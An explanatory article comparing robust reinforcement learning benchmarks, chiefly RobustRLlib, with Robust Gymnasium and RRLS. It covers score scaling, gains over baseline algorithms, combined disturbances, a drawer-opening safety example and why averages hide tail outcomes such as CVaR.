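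RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of robust methods so far. It tests 17 robust methods and six standard ones under 273 combinations of task and disturbance. Most policies train on the normal task and meet the disturbances only in testing. The standard procedure trains each method five times and tests each run for 20 episodes per condition, always with the same evaluation seed. It tests the final policy from each run, which avoids the bias from picking the best point in training, although one method uses its own rule to choose its best policy.

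Scores come from the mean return R:

score = 100 × (R − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For the hopper, the low reference is a random policy and the high one is an expert, so a mean return of 1,607 scores 50.

The main comparison covers 14 robust methods and the six standard ones under 220 of the conditions, which are divided into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew.

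Part of that lead comes from the standard algorithms that many robust methods build on, which are already strong. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare each method with the algorithm it builds on where they can. Online methods in the table continue to interact with a simulator during training.

| Type of method | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over its own starting algorithm (95% interval) |
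|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changes the simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, uses a generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The methods that use a generative model do best in the middle column, but their gain over their own starting algorithm is small and might be zero. Even the more careful comparison is somewhat uneven, because two of the three methods in the first row trained for about five million steps, while their starting algorithm trained for two million. Domain randomisation, in the second row, trained the walking robots on changes of up to 10%, so the mildest tests are at the edge of its training range.

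The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. Among online methods, domain randomisation performed best under altered physics, its stated target, and also under delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts the policy's observations, performed best when either observations or actions were disturbed. Among offline methods, the best performer depended on the type of disturbance. Nearly all of these results come from the hopper, so the ranking could differ on other robots.

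Combining disturbances lowered scores the most. ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods, each fell below half their normal score on both tasks tested. But some of the changes were extreme. For a robot arm that pushes an object, the masses of the arm's parts ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values. The result is a good reason to test disturbances together rather than only one at a time, but it doesn't show how much a realistic combination would lower performance.

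The earlier drawer-opening example shows why one score isn't enough. Under 14 conditions outside the usual training ranges, SPiDR and domain randomisation both opened the drawer in nearly every episode (about 99.6% for SPiDR). SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. The 84% figure doesn't measure how far the other episodes went over budget.

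The 10.3-point and 5.1-point leads, the gains in the table and the falls under combined disturbances are all averages, so they don't show tail outcomes. A robot that always scores 60 has the same average as one that scores 80 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. The intervals don't distinguish the two either, because they show how the average might change with new training runs. The drawer figures count bad episodes but don't measure how bad those episodes were.

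Chen and colleagues could add CVaR to their results without further simulation, because each online method in the main comparison was already tested on about 11,000 episodes.

### What the other benchmarks measure

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer more than 60 tasks in which the user can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. In one setting, disturbances chosen by a language model lowered a standard algorithm's performance more than random noise did. They usually score an agent by its return in the environment where it will work, and mention CVaR and the worst case only as alternatives. In many of their tests, the agent also meets the disturbance during training, so those tests measure whether it can learn under disturbance rather than whether it can cope with an unfamiliar one.

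RRLS covers fewer kinds of change but reports the worst model separately from the average.

| Benchmark | What changes | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| RRLS | Physical parameters and outside forces | Average and worst model |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions and environment | Return in the deployment environment |
| RobustRLlib | The same, plus delays and changes to the scene or goal | Scaled mean return, with separate safety figures on two tasks |

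RRLS is therefore the most useful of the three for an engineer who wants to protect against a bad model, and RobustRLlib is the most useful for comparing many methods. None of them uses CVaR as its main score. A later version of the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as promising but new and not yet widely adopted.
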